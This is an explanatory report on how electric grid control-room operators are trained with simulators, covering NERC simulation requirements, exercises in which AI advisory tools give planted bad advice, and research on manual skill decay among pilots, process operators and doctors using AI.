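Frequency depends on the balance between generation and demand. In a large interconnection, an imbalance of 2,000 megawatts might move the frequency by 0.1 hertz, so reconnecting a town that uses 40 megawatts lowers it by only 0.002 hertz. After a blackout, the same town might be part of a small electrical island where an imbalance of 20 megawatts moves the frequency by 0.1 hertz. Reconnecting the town there lowers it by 0.2 hertz, from 60 to 59.8. Operators can therefore learn redispatch fairly well on a simulator with a crude model of frequency, but they will learn restoration badly.

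The simulator also keeps the true state of the grid separate from the readings on the screen, which makes it useful for training on advisory tools. An instructor can put 440 megawatts on a line, freeze its meter at 380, and know throughout the exercise which figure is right.

The value of simulator training depends on how accurately the simulator models the grid. Suppose a real line has a protective relay that disconnects it above 700 megawatts, but the engineers who built the simulator left the relay out. During a storm exercise, a second fault pushes the flow on the line to 720 megawatts. The trainee sees a severe overload and starts to relieve it. On the real grid, the relay would already have disconnected the line, and its 720 megawatts would have moved to other lines. The trainee has practised solving the wrong problem and cannot tell from the screen.

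The opposite fault is a simulator whose software is too accurate. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic et al., 2021) reports that companies often set operating limits with one kind of network model and look for violations with another. Errors in these models can cause false alarms or hide real problems. If a company builds its simulated grid and its simulated contingency analysis from the same data, the analysis will never be wrong about the grid, and trainees may learn to trust it too much.

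### One overload, from event to debriefing

An exercise on the overloaded line could take half an hour, followed by a debriefing about as long. The trainee knows the grid and has the alarm assistant running, as on a normal shift.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The instructor trips the parallel line and freezes the meter on the remaining one at 380 megawatts. The true flow is 440. |
| 1 | The alarm assistant reads the frozen meter and reports 20 megawatts to spare. |
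| 4 | The trainee notices that the other meters at the substation don't balance, and phones the neighbouring control center for its reading. |
| 5 | The instructor, as the neighbour, reports 440 megawatts. |
| 12 | The trainee has chosen two plants, tested the plan in contingency analysis and called them. |
| 28 | The plants finish moving 160 megawatts, and the flow reaches 400. |

The trainee finishes two minutes before the emergency rating runs out. For a more experienced operator, the instructor could add a setback at minute 20, when the plants have moved 80 megawatts and the flow is down to 420. The plant that is raising its output develops a fault and can go no higher. A replacement plant would need eight minutes to supply the remaining 80 megawatts, so the operator has two minutes to find one.

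Before showing the true figures in the debriefing, the instructor should ask what the trainee believed the flow was at each stage, because the simulator's log can't record those beliefs.

Finishing time alone is a poor guide to what an operator needs to learn. One operator might spot the frozen meter at minute 2 and take ten minutes to plan the redispatch. Another might not notice the meter until minute 9 and then plan the redispatch in three minutes. Both would call the plants at minute 12 and finish at minute 28. The first needs practice choosing plants, while the second, who may have been lucky, needs practice checking the assistant.

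### Replicas, generic simulators and tabletop drills

A full-replica simulator models the company's own network and runs its own control-room software. Operators practise with the substations and displays they know, so they can learn, for example, that a particular plant is on the wrong side of a bottleneck. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, companies prefer dispatcher training simulators for exercises because they are the most realistic way to practise responding to specific events. But many companies struggle to maintain one, because someone has to write the scenarios and keep the model working. Each new line or software update adds to that work.

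A generic simulator represents an invented or simplified grid, often with different screens from the ones operators use at work. Operators can use it to learn how power divides between parallel lines or why frequency falls when a generator trips, and several companies can share the cost. However, it can't show whether an operator knows the local procedure or can find the right display quickly.

In a tabletop drill, people talk through an emergency. A facilitator announces that a line has tripped, and the operators explain what they would do and whom they would call. This works well for finding unclear responsibilities and practicing decisions such as when to disconnect customers. But the facilitator has to judge the effect of each action. If an operator proposes using the wrong plant to relieve an overload and the facilitator doesn't notice, the drill continues as if the action had worked.

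Even a tabletop drill can include bad advice from an alarm assistant. The facilitator can hand out a printout of the assistant's screen showing 380 megawatts, along with the other meter readings, and ask for a decision. This costs almost nothing and suits a small utility with no simulator, but it doesn't test whether operators would look for the other readings on their own.

### What R4 requires

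R4 is the only requirement in PER-005-2 that deals with simulation, and it covers only some companies. A Reliability Coordinator, Balancing Authority, Transmission Operator or Transmission Owner must comply if it meets either of two conditions:

- it has operational authority or control over facilities with an established IROL
- it has established protection systems or operating guides to mitigate IROL violations

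A company that meets neither condition can train all its operators with tabletop drills and still comply with R4. Our overloaded line would not by itself bring its owner under R4, because an ordinary thermal limit is not an IROL.

Companies that R4 covers must use simulation when they train their System Operators or local control center operators for emergencies. They can use a simulator or any other technology that "replicates the operational behavior of the BES" (Bulk Electric System, the high-voltage grid to which the standards apply). R4 does not specify how many hours the training must last or how often it must happen. Companies must have records showing that their operators completed training that included simulation. A day-long class with one hour on a simulator would seem to meet the requirement.

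Companies must comply with R4 if they have an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL), but NERC explains in its rationale that R4 mandates a training technology and does not require training on IROLs. A company could therefore have a simulator because of an IROL and use it every year to rehearse something else. The systematic approach under R1 should prevent this, since a company with an IROL will presumably have a task for staying within it.

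R4 refers to the "behavior of the BES", so a simulator that reproduces the grid could meet it without including the alarm assistant, the demand forecast or the redispatch tool. This would be true even if the company's operators never worked without those tools on shift. The wording also doesn't clearly require a full replica of the company's grid. A generic simulator reproduces how a high-voltage grid behaves, though an auditor might ask how training on an invented network prepares operators for the company's own emergencies.

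Under the final standard, a company that comes under R4 for the first time has 12 months to comply. NERC's *PER-005 Standards White Paper* (2013) reports that the informal group that drafted the change thought six months would be enough and had heard no objections by then. The longer period gives companies time to obtain the technology. During that time, operators may be responsible for a limit whose violation could cause cascading outages, although R4 does not yet require any simulation.

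R4 has a Medium risk factor and only one severity level, Severe. A company that has verified 37 of its 40 operators commits a Moderate violation of R3, but if three of the 40 miss the simulator training, the company has, on a plain reading, committed a Severe violation of R4.

### Where the training hours come from

Now that the 32-hour rule is gone, fixed training hours come mostly from requirements outside PER-005-2. The largest source is the NERC certificate that System Operators must hold. Under the certification program's long-standing rules, operators renew it every three years by completing 140 to 200 hours of approved continuing education, depending on the type of certificate. At least 30 of those hours must cover NERC standards and at least 30 must use simulation. This averages 47 to 67 hours a year, including at least ten in simulation. NERC can change these totals without revising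 PER-005-2, so the current certification manual may list different figures.

NERC's continuing-education manual defines "simulation" more broadly than R4 does. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that the manual counts tabletop exercises, emergency drills and practice of emergency procedures, as well as work on an operator training simulator. A two-hour restoration course from 360training carries two simulation hours, so fifteen courses of that length would supply all 30 simulation hours needed to renew a certificate. An operator could therefore renew without using a simulator, but an employer covered by R4 would still have to provide one.

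The hours are also credited to the individual operator, who may choose courses that have little to do with the employer's tasks. An operator can complete thirty hours of simulation on another grid without demonstrating the ability to relieve an overload on the employer's grid, with or without the local redispatch tool.

NERC's emergency-operations standards add training in restoring the grid after a blackout. EOP-005 requires Transmission Operators to train their System Operators in restoration every year, but doesn't specify how many hours. EOP-006 requires each Reliability Coordinator to run two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year, and to ask each Transmission Operator in its restoration plan to take part at least once every two years. These exercises bring several companies together, which a company's own simulator sessions often don't. But they concentrate on restoration,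 and an operator who is good at that may still be slow to notice a frozen meter during normal operations.

PER-003-2 does not require a Transmission Owner's local operators to hold a certificate, and R4 does not apply if their employer has no IROL responsibilities. In that case, only the employer's training program determines how many hours they spend in simulation.

### What simulation teaches grid operators

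There is good reason to expect simulators to help. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some emergencies are so rare that an operator may go a whole career without handling one, yet must still be able to. A simulator may provide the only practice an operator gets for these emergencies.

In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in December 2025, Kroposki describes operators' work using psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model. In this model, experts under time pressure recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before, recall what worked, and check mentally or with a study whether it will work again. They rarely compare a list of options. Simulators can also help by giving operators cases they might not meet in years on shift, though practice with frozen meters may not help them recognise other kinds of failure.

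The evidence that grid operators learn these things is much weaker than the reasoning. Companies' preference for realistic simulators reflects what trainers value and doesn't show what trainees can do afterwards. The Berlin experiments give the best evidence that practising with a faulty aid helps, but they tested students on the same simulator soon after the training. The grid trials at TenneT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used real operators or engineers, but they tested tools and did not measure the effect of training.

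NERC's review of incidents traced few of them to human error or poor training, but it did not compare operators who had trained on simulators with operators who hadn't. The low number could mean that training works or that grid failures mostly have other causes.

One utility would find it hard to determine with a single test whether simulator training works better than tabletop drills. For example, a company with 40 operators might give half of them simulator training and the other half tabletop drills, then test everyone on a new emergency and find that 16 of the 20 in the simulator group pass, compared with 10 of the 20 in the tabletop group. If the two kinds of training were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, nearly one time in ten. The simulator group would also have an advantage if the test took place on the machine they had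 trained on.

Performance on shift would be better evidence. If each of the company's 40 operators handles four serious overloads a year, it has 160 to study. It could train half the operators in January and the rest in July, then use the overloads between those dates, about 40 per group, to compare how long each group took to first call a power plant. The comparison wouldn't reveal much about rare emergencies, or about how operators handle bad advice if the tool is usually right. But it would test whether operators use the skill in the real control room, and the company would need only its ordinary logs and a training schedule it has to write anyway. Several utilities could run the same comparison and pool their results.

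### Why a tool may fail differently in the simulator

A machine-learning alarm assistant may behave differently on a simulator than on the real grid, even though the EMS copy produces alarms and measurements in the usual format. The assistant has learned from patterns in past data, and simulated data may have different patterns. A conventional program follows rules that its programmers wrote, so it should treat a simulated reading of 440 megawatts like a real one.

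Real measurements arrive late, disagree slightly with each other and sometimes drop out, while simulated ones are often clean and consistent unless an engineer has added faults. Simulators can also produce fewer alarms. Kroposki's slides mention floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. If the simulator's model omits minor equipment and produces only 100 an hour for the same storm, the assistant has far less to sort through and may perform better than it would in real operation. Operators would then leave the exercise trusting it too much.

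A tool can also perform worse in the simulator than on the real grid. Kroposki shows the training simulator with its own network model, separate from the one used in operations. If nobody has added last year's new line to the training model, a redispatch tool that learned from recent data may recommend a plan that makes sense on the real grid but fails in the exercise, which teaches the trainee to reject good advice.

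An exercise usually starts from a snapshot of the grid at one moment, but a forecasting tool may need the previous week's data to predict demand. A tool that updates hourly will also update only twice in a two-hour exercise, so trainees see very little of how its errors develop.

Tools such as eGridGPT test their own advice on a digital twin of the grid. On shift, the twin will differ from the real grid in some respects, so bad advice can pass the test. In a training simulator, the same model could serve as both the twin and the "real" grid. Every plan that passed the test would then work exactly as predicted, and operators would never see the most important kind of failure, in which a plan passes the test but fails on the grid.

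Before training operators, a company can measure how differently the tool performs on simulated and real data. It could run the tool on recorded data from 100 past events, then recreate those events in the simulator and run the tool again. It should compare the results event by event, because the total error rates can match even when the tool makes different mistakes. Suppose the tool is wrong on ten recordings and ten recreations, but only two events are in both groups. The error rate is 10% each time, yet eight of the ten mistakes operators would see in training are ones the tool did not make on the real data.

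Even if the simulator's copy of the tool matches the live version at first, the vendor may later update only the live version. The purchase contract should cover updates to both.

### Planting realistic bad advice

Instructors can't rely on the tool to make a mistake during an exercise. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong, an exercise with ten recommendations has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes (0.95¹⁰). Instructors can deliberately introduce bad advice in several ways, each with a drawback.

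| Method | What the instructor does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the data | Freezes a simulated meter and lets the tool respond | The tool may not make the expected mistake |
| Replay a real error | Reloads the conditions and advice from a past mistake | Operators may remember the event |
| Replace the output | Displays prepared advice in the tool's usual format | Unrealistic errors are too easy to spot |
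| Use an outdated model | Leaves a recent grid change out of the tool's data | The resulting errors are hard to predict |

Corrupting the data is the best way to simulate a frozen meter, because the false reading then appears everywhere it would in a real control room. The assistant repeats it, the line's display shows it, and the other meters' readings conflict with it. Changing only the assistant's message would make the test much easier, because the trainee could catch the error by looking at the line's own display.

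Language models make this method less reliable because their wording or conclusions may change from one run to the next. An instructor who needs 40 operators to face the same error should record one bad answer and show it to all of them.

Prepared advice needs as much care as the rest of the scenario. Operators will recognize "XYZ-999" as a fake breaker name, but they might be fooled by a real breaker from the next substation, especially if the explanation is otherwise correct. An experienced operator should review the material. Instructors should also save the live tool's mistakes as they occur, because these are better than any they are likely to invent.

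The sample conversation in Kroposki's slides would make a good starting point for an exercise. An alarm assistant reports that lines at many substations are down and no measurements are coming in, and asks whether to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and falling frequency and offers, in separate yes-or-no questions, to rerun the power-flow study and redispatch generation. Finally, it warns that demand will rise within two hours and that the first level of energy emergency is possible, and brings up the relevant procedure.

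An instructor could change one fact in this sequence so that the data link has failed but the lines are still in service. An assistant that mistakes missing measurements for line outages will calculate overloads that don't exist, and a trainee who keeps answering "yes" will redispatch the grid unnecessarily. Every later step follows logically from the first mistake, so the trainee has to question the start of the conversation rather than the latest message, which the yes-or-no format makes harder.

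Good scenarios can also combine failures that share a cause. Automatic generation control, the conventional program that adjusts power plants to keep the grid in balance, often suspends itself when it receives a bad value, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues, and operators must then dispatch generation by hand. That value could also cause the alarm assistant to give false advice within the same minute, just as the operator's workload rises. Separate exercises on each failure would not prepare operators to handle both at once.

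Exercises with forecasting tools can draw on real disasters, whose conditions a scenario writer might reject as too extreme. Texas planners estimated a typical winter peak of 57 gigawatts and an extreme one of 67, but demand reached 69 in the cold of February 2021, according to Kroposki. An exercise based on the planners' extreme case would have understated demand by 2 gigawatts. A company could use the day of that peak to show operators how a forecast behaves when demand goes outside the range it was built for, provided the company also recreates the weeks of data that the tool needs.

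### AI as scenario writer and examiner

Trainers could use AI to help write and update exercises, which takes a lot of work. In 2025, Kroposki listed workforce training among the uses of AI in grid operation. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes a more specific plan in the nuclear industry, an October 2026 agreement between Nuclearn, which develops AI for nuclear plants, and GSE Solutions, which makes plant simulators. The companies plan to offer software that builds a scenario from an instructor's description in ordinary language, summarises each trainee's performance, adapts quizzes to that performance, and explains the physics of the plant during a session. They announced no results, and nuclear plants differ from grids, but the same functions would be useful in a grid simulator.

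A simulator can catch some mistakes in an AI-written scenario. If the scenario includes a transmission line that doesn't exist or an impossible power flow, the power system model will reject it or fail to find a solution. The simulator won't flag a scenario that is physically possible but teaches nothing, such as an overload that disappears before the trainee can act, so an instructor still needs to run each scenario once before using it.

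In 2021, Cassiadoro and colleagues proposed a "smart" simulator that would assess trainees by detecting signs of missing knowledge. Their examples include changing generation in a way that worsens an overload, and connecting a reactor, which lowers voltage, before disconnecting a capacitor that is raising it. The simulator would also detect poor habits, such as opening several breakers too quickly to have checked each one, or skipping displays that a decision depends on.

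Simple rules could detect most of these without a language model. For example, if the flow rises from 440 to 450 megawatts after a redispatch, the plan probably used the wrong plant. A language model would be more useful for summarizing the log, but it might describe a check that never happened. The instructor should be able to click from each statement to the log entry that supports it.

Cassiadoro and colleagues also wanted the simulator to adjust the difficulty to each learner, since most existing scenarios are the same for everyone. That would probably improve the training, but it makes scores hard to compare. An operator who gets 90% on easy cases may be weaker than one who gets 70% on hard ones. A company that uses the simulator to verify operators under R3 should keep a fixed set of cases for that purpose and use the adaptive ones for practice.

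Under the second part of the nuclear agreement, Nuclearn will also use simulators and their data to develop decision support for plant operators. A tool trained on a simulator will tend to do well in that simulator, including on scenarios written by the same company's software. If the company's software also grades the operators, it could treat the tool's advice as the right answer and mark an operator down for correctly rejecting it. A utility buying such a package should have its own instructors write the exercises in which the tool gives bad advice and decide what counts as a pass.

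## Whether simulator practice keeps manual skill intact

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process takes away the practice its operators need to step in when the automation fails. Companies keep operators in the control room to handle failures, but give them little to do the rest of the time. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, based the argument on earlier research on memory and process control and ran no new experiment.

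The argument is that manual skill can fade with disuse. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing the result. A once-skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore no longer be skilled. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and probably have neither.

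Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, which an operator with 14 minutes to relieve an overload doesn't have time to do.

Bainbridge argued that people who follow computer advice react more slowly than people who have worked out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. A redispatch tool can therefore weaken an operator's skill at finding the 160 megawatts unaided, even if it leaves every decision to the operator.

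The loss of manual skill may take years to show. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A utility that installs a redispatch tool in 2027 might see no problem for a decade, because most of its operators learned the job without one. In a later paper that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judges these problems still unresolved.

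### How much practice is enough

Some people think periodic simulator practice is enough to keep manual skill intact. Operators with a redispatch tool no longer choose which plants to adjust, but they still watch flows, run contingency analysis and phone power plants every day, so they keep using much of the skill. People also tend to relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it. A day or two in a simulator each year might bring back whatever has faded, at no risk to the grid.

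Others would accept simulation only if it is frequent and the assistant is turned off, because an operator who rehearses storms with it running mostly practises using the assistant. Fast relearning doesn't help much, because in a real emergency the operator has to get it right the first time.

The most demanding view is that only regular manual work on shift preserves the skill. A simulator exercise lasts half an hour, and everyone in it knows that something is about to go wrong. Real work also brings odd cases that no instructor thought of. Bainbridge leaned toward this view. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, and added, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided."

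The disagreement is partly about facts. If periodic simulation is enough, people who use automation daily and train once or twice a year should still perform well without the automation. If the skill instead depends on regular manual work, people who still do part of the job by hand should stay good at that part.

### How fast unused skills fade

The most familiar figures come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, who pooled 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that performance in Arthur's data was almost unchanged within a day of training, but about 1.4 standard deviations lower after a year or more without practice. A drop that large would put an average person below about 92% of the group, if everyone else stayed the same.

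That figure is based on very little data. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2%, about four results, came from gaps longer than a year. A 2013 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues included only tasks relevant to workplaces and found a smaller loss of about 0.7 standard deviations after three to six months. It had no data on longer gaps.

Tatel then assembled a much larger collection, published as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half their gains from training in about 6.5 months when researchers scored accuracy, 13 months when they scored speed, and 11 months when they scored a mixture. An operator relieving an overload needs both accuracy and speed. If the same pattern held, the ability to pick the right plants would fade faster than the ability to work quickly.

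These results do not cover diagnosis. Tatel included only skills with a physical component and left out tasks in which people merely recite a procedure or recognise the right answer. Planning a redispatch takes a few clicks and phone calls, and the hard part is mental. The studies also compare people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a gap, whereas a veteran operator has years of practice. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) lists faults in how researchers design and analyse such studies, and says there is still no definitive answer to how much skill survives disuse.

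### Yearly sessions and quarterly ones

The interval between sessions matters. If, purely for illustration, an operator loses half of a trained skill every 12 months without practice and each session restores it fully, the share left after *m* months is 0.5 raised to the power *m*/12. The operator would have 50% of the skill just before a yearly session and about 84% just before a quarterly one.

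Suppose training cut the time an operator needs to plan a redispatch from 24 minutes to 12, and this 12-minute gain fades at the assumed rate. The table also shows a faster rate, based on the 6.5 months from the accuracy results.

| Time between sessions | Skill left, if half goes in 12 months | Planning time | Skill left, if half goes in 6.5 months | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 18.0 minutes | 28% | 20.7 minutes |
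| 6 months | 71% | 15.5 minutes | 53% | 17.7 minutes |
| 3 months | 84% | 13.9 minutes | 73% | 15.3 minutes |
| 1 month | 94% | 12.7 minutes | 90% | 13.2 minutes |

The operator has 14 minutes. At the slower rate, quarterly sessions are just frequent enough, but six-monthly ones are not. At the faster rate, even quarterly sessions are too infrequent, and the utility would need closer to monthly practice.

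These figures are for the point just before the next session, when skill is lowest. An overload can come at any time, so the average over the whole cycle also matters. At the slower rate, that average is about 72% with yearly sessions and 92% with quarterly ones. The shape of the decline matters less than its speed. If skill fell in a straight line and still lost half in 12 months, quarterly sessions would leave 88% at the lowest point instead of 84%.

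The calculation assumes that each session fully restores the skill, which is probably too optimistic. It also assumes that operators get no practice between sessions, which is too pessimistic for anyone who still plans an occasional redispatch by hand. A utility should replace both assumptions with its own test results as soon as it has some.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Evidence from aviation bears much more directly on diagnosis. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, much of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored what the pilots did.

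Hand-flying held up well. The pilots were a little rusty but made few serious errors, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director calculates which way to steer and displays it.)

Navigation was much worse. Every pilot had learned to navigate with older radio equipment, but none had practised it recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

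Casner and colleagues then gave the pilots false instrument readings and, without telling them, disabled the warnings that normally report such failures. When the altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, a correct reading was available elsewhere in the cockpit, but in the airspeed failure every display was wrong.

| False reading | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Got into trouble |
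|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The faulty altimeter closely resembles a frozen meter. Nearly all the pilots noticed something odd, and most eventually worked out what it was, but 12 of the 16 had already followed the false reading by more than 300 feet, including all five who failed to look at another altimeter. With the false airspeed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

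This is evidence against periodic simulation being enough, since airline pilots already get regular refresher training. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in that training did no better than the other nine. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures. That would fit the Berlin experiments, in which students who had practised with one kind of failure were no better at catching another. But a comparison of seven pilots with nine could easily miss a real benefit, and it relies on the pilots' own accounts of their training.

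The study also can't prove that automation caused the weakness, because Casner and colleagues had no scores from before these pilots began using automation and no comparison group that flew without it. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing false readings. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained their handling of the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills had declined significantly.

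Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer running, their minds were off the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated for themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, though this may be because weaker pilots are more prone to mind-wandering. The researchers think pilots may keep their skills without turning the automation off if they follow closely what it does, but they doubt that people can learn to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

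To stay sharp, eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot but left the flight director on, so they moved the controls but followed the computer's guidance. Casner and colleagues think this probably doesn't maintain a pilot's instrument-scanning skill. A utility would make the same mistake if it turned off the redispatch tool for practice but left on an assistant that suggests which side of the bottleneck to raise generation on.

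### Which refreshers work in process control

Some experiments have tested refresher training directly. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, a quarter of them practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another quarter took a single test without it, and a third group rehearsed the steps in written exercises such as putting them in order. The rest had no refresher training. In the third week, the 226 students who had reached a minimum standard in the initial training had to start the plant from memory.

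| Kind of start-up | Practice | One test | Written rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of steps | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Last steps depend on a reading | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two procedures at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

The figures are the students' mistakes as a share of those possible. Practice gave the lowest figure every time. But students had four attempts and a manual when practicing, and only one attempt and no manual when tested, so the experiment doesn't show that practice is better than testing for the same effort.

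The task in the middle row is the closest to an operator's work, because students had to read a temperature and choose the matching steps. On this task, the three refreshers taken together had no clear advantage over doing nothing, although practice still led to fewer mistakes than the single test. The task still differs from diagnosis, because the students knew both sets of steps in advance and only had to recognise which one applied, while an operator with a frozen meter has to work out that the reading is false.

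Practice preserved only part of the skill, even over a few weeks. On the fixed start-up, the practice group's average purified output fell from 329 litres at the end of its first training to 207 in the final test. The average for the group with no refresher fell from 337 to 83. The comparison exaggerates both losses, because the earlier figure is each student's best of four attempts and the later one is a first attempt. Still, either the refresher did not fully restore the skill or some of it faded again within weeks, which is a reason to treat the 84% for quarterly sessions as optimistic.

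*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, each with 68 people. Practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill. People who rehearsed in writing or took knowledge tests retained their knowledge of the procedure, but their ability to carry it out declined moderately. A utility that relied on an annual quiz could therefore get good scores for years from operators who were slowly losing the ability to relieve an overload.

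Even watching a video can help people recall a skill, according to a review by Klostermann and colleagues that Ruhr-University Bochum (2022) summarises. The review also found that less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises than from going over the task mentally, so a utility short of simulator time could give more of it to its newer operators. *What should I do now?* reports a trial in which 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after refreshing their emergency skills in virtual reality. Because the participants were trainees, the trial didn't test whether such practice preserves skill built up over years.

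### Doctors working without their AI

Colonoscopy is closer to machine-learning advice than aircraft automation or start-up procedures are, because the software marks possible growths on the screen and the doctor decides what to do. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors at four Polish centers became worse at finding growths without the software after they had begun using it for other patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the study compared 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived with 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

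The result bears on the dispute about manual work because these doctors never stopped working by hand. The 648 unaided examinations average about 11 per doctor per month. If the software did weaken their skill, regular manual work on the job was not enough to prevent it. They may instead have kept the skill but looked less carefully on days without the software because they had got used to its help. The patients would have been no better off, but a utility would need a different remedy than it would for lost skill.

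The software may also not have been the cause. Nobody assigned doctors at random to use it, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The team didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas found per patient also fell, but by an amount that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

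A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

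| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the software. After it was removed, their detection rate was not clearly different from their starting rate, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors ended lower than they began, five higher and two about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

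This is encouraging, but a modest loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which lasted well over a year for many of them, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

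Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some patients while still using the software on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once people go back to working alone. That would be more reassuring for medicine than for the grid, because an operator whose tool fails during a storm, like the Polish doctors, has no time to readjust.

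In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* classed the evidence that AI weakens doctors' unaided skill as an early signal, because it came from a single before-and-after study. Spotting a growth on a video also depends more on perception than on diagnosis. The pilots' trouble with false instrument readings is the finding most relevant to the skill a grid operator would need, but it comes from only 16 people.

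### Testing it on grid operators

None of this research involved grid operators, and the trials at TenneT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did not test whether months of using a tool had changed what people could do without it. The nearest comparison among control rooms is air traffic control. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone) describes simulator sessions with five military controllers, but it was a preliminary study of how to measure skill decay and was far too small to estimate how fast skills decay.

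A utility about to install a redispatch tool could produce better evidence than any of these studies if it starts testing its operators before the tool goes live. It would have all 40 operators relieve a few simulated overloads unaided, and record how long each operator took and how many chose the right plants. These results would provide the baseline that the pilot study lacked.

The follow-up is harder to arrange because every test is also practice. Retesting the same operators every three months would show how well they do with quarterly practice, but not how fast the skill fades without it. The utility could instead retest 20 operators after six months and the other 20 after a year, with no tool-off practice before the retest. Only the first attempt should count, since people relearn quickly. If the utility would rather not leave half its staff unpractised for a year, it could retest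 one group after three months and the other after six.

If the average planning time rises from 12 minutes to 13 in six months, two sessions a year may be enough. If it rises to 16, the utility should address the problem before the next storm season. Comparing operators who learned the job before the tool arrived with those who joined afterwards would also show whether Bainbridge's worry about later generations applies.

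### The cost and risk of three remedies

#### Simulator sessions with the tool off

Giving 40 operators four one-hour simulator sessions each per year takes 160 hours of operators' time and, with one-on-one instruction, another 160 hours of instructors' time. One session a year would take a quarter of that. The utility also has to cover the operators' shifts while they train, but practice in a simulator can't overload a real line.

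The main risk is that simulator practice gives operators false confidence. If every session features the same two parallel lines, operators will get better at that exercise and perhaps at little else. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies because nobody can simulate unknown faults, but an instructor can still present faults that are new to the trainee. In some sessions the tool should also fail halfway through, so that operators practise taking over from it as well as working without it.

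Smaller utilities may not need much equipment. Bainbridge thought simple pictures could train people to detect faults that show in a single snapshot. A frozen meter often shows this way, so the printout from a tabletop drill would be enough. Operators need a simulation that changes over time to learn how to spot a battery that will run out in an hour and how the grid responds to a correction.

#### Manual shifts

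On a manual shift, the utility hides the tool's advice from the operator. This takes no classroom time and maintains the operator's continuous awareness of the grid, which an occasional exercise can't do. It also shows whether the utility could still operate if the tool were down for a day.

Working one manual shift a month gives operators little practice in emergencies. An operator who works 200 shifts a year and meets four serious overloads sees one every 50 shifts, and so would relieve one by hand only about once every four years. Manual shifts would preserve everyday judgment, such as noticing that a line is slowly approaching its limit, but an operator who relied on them alone would be almost as unpractised in a storm as one who never worked manually.

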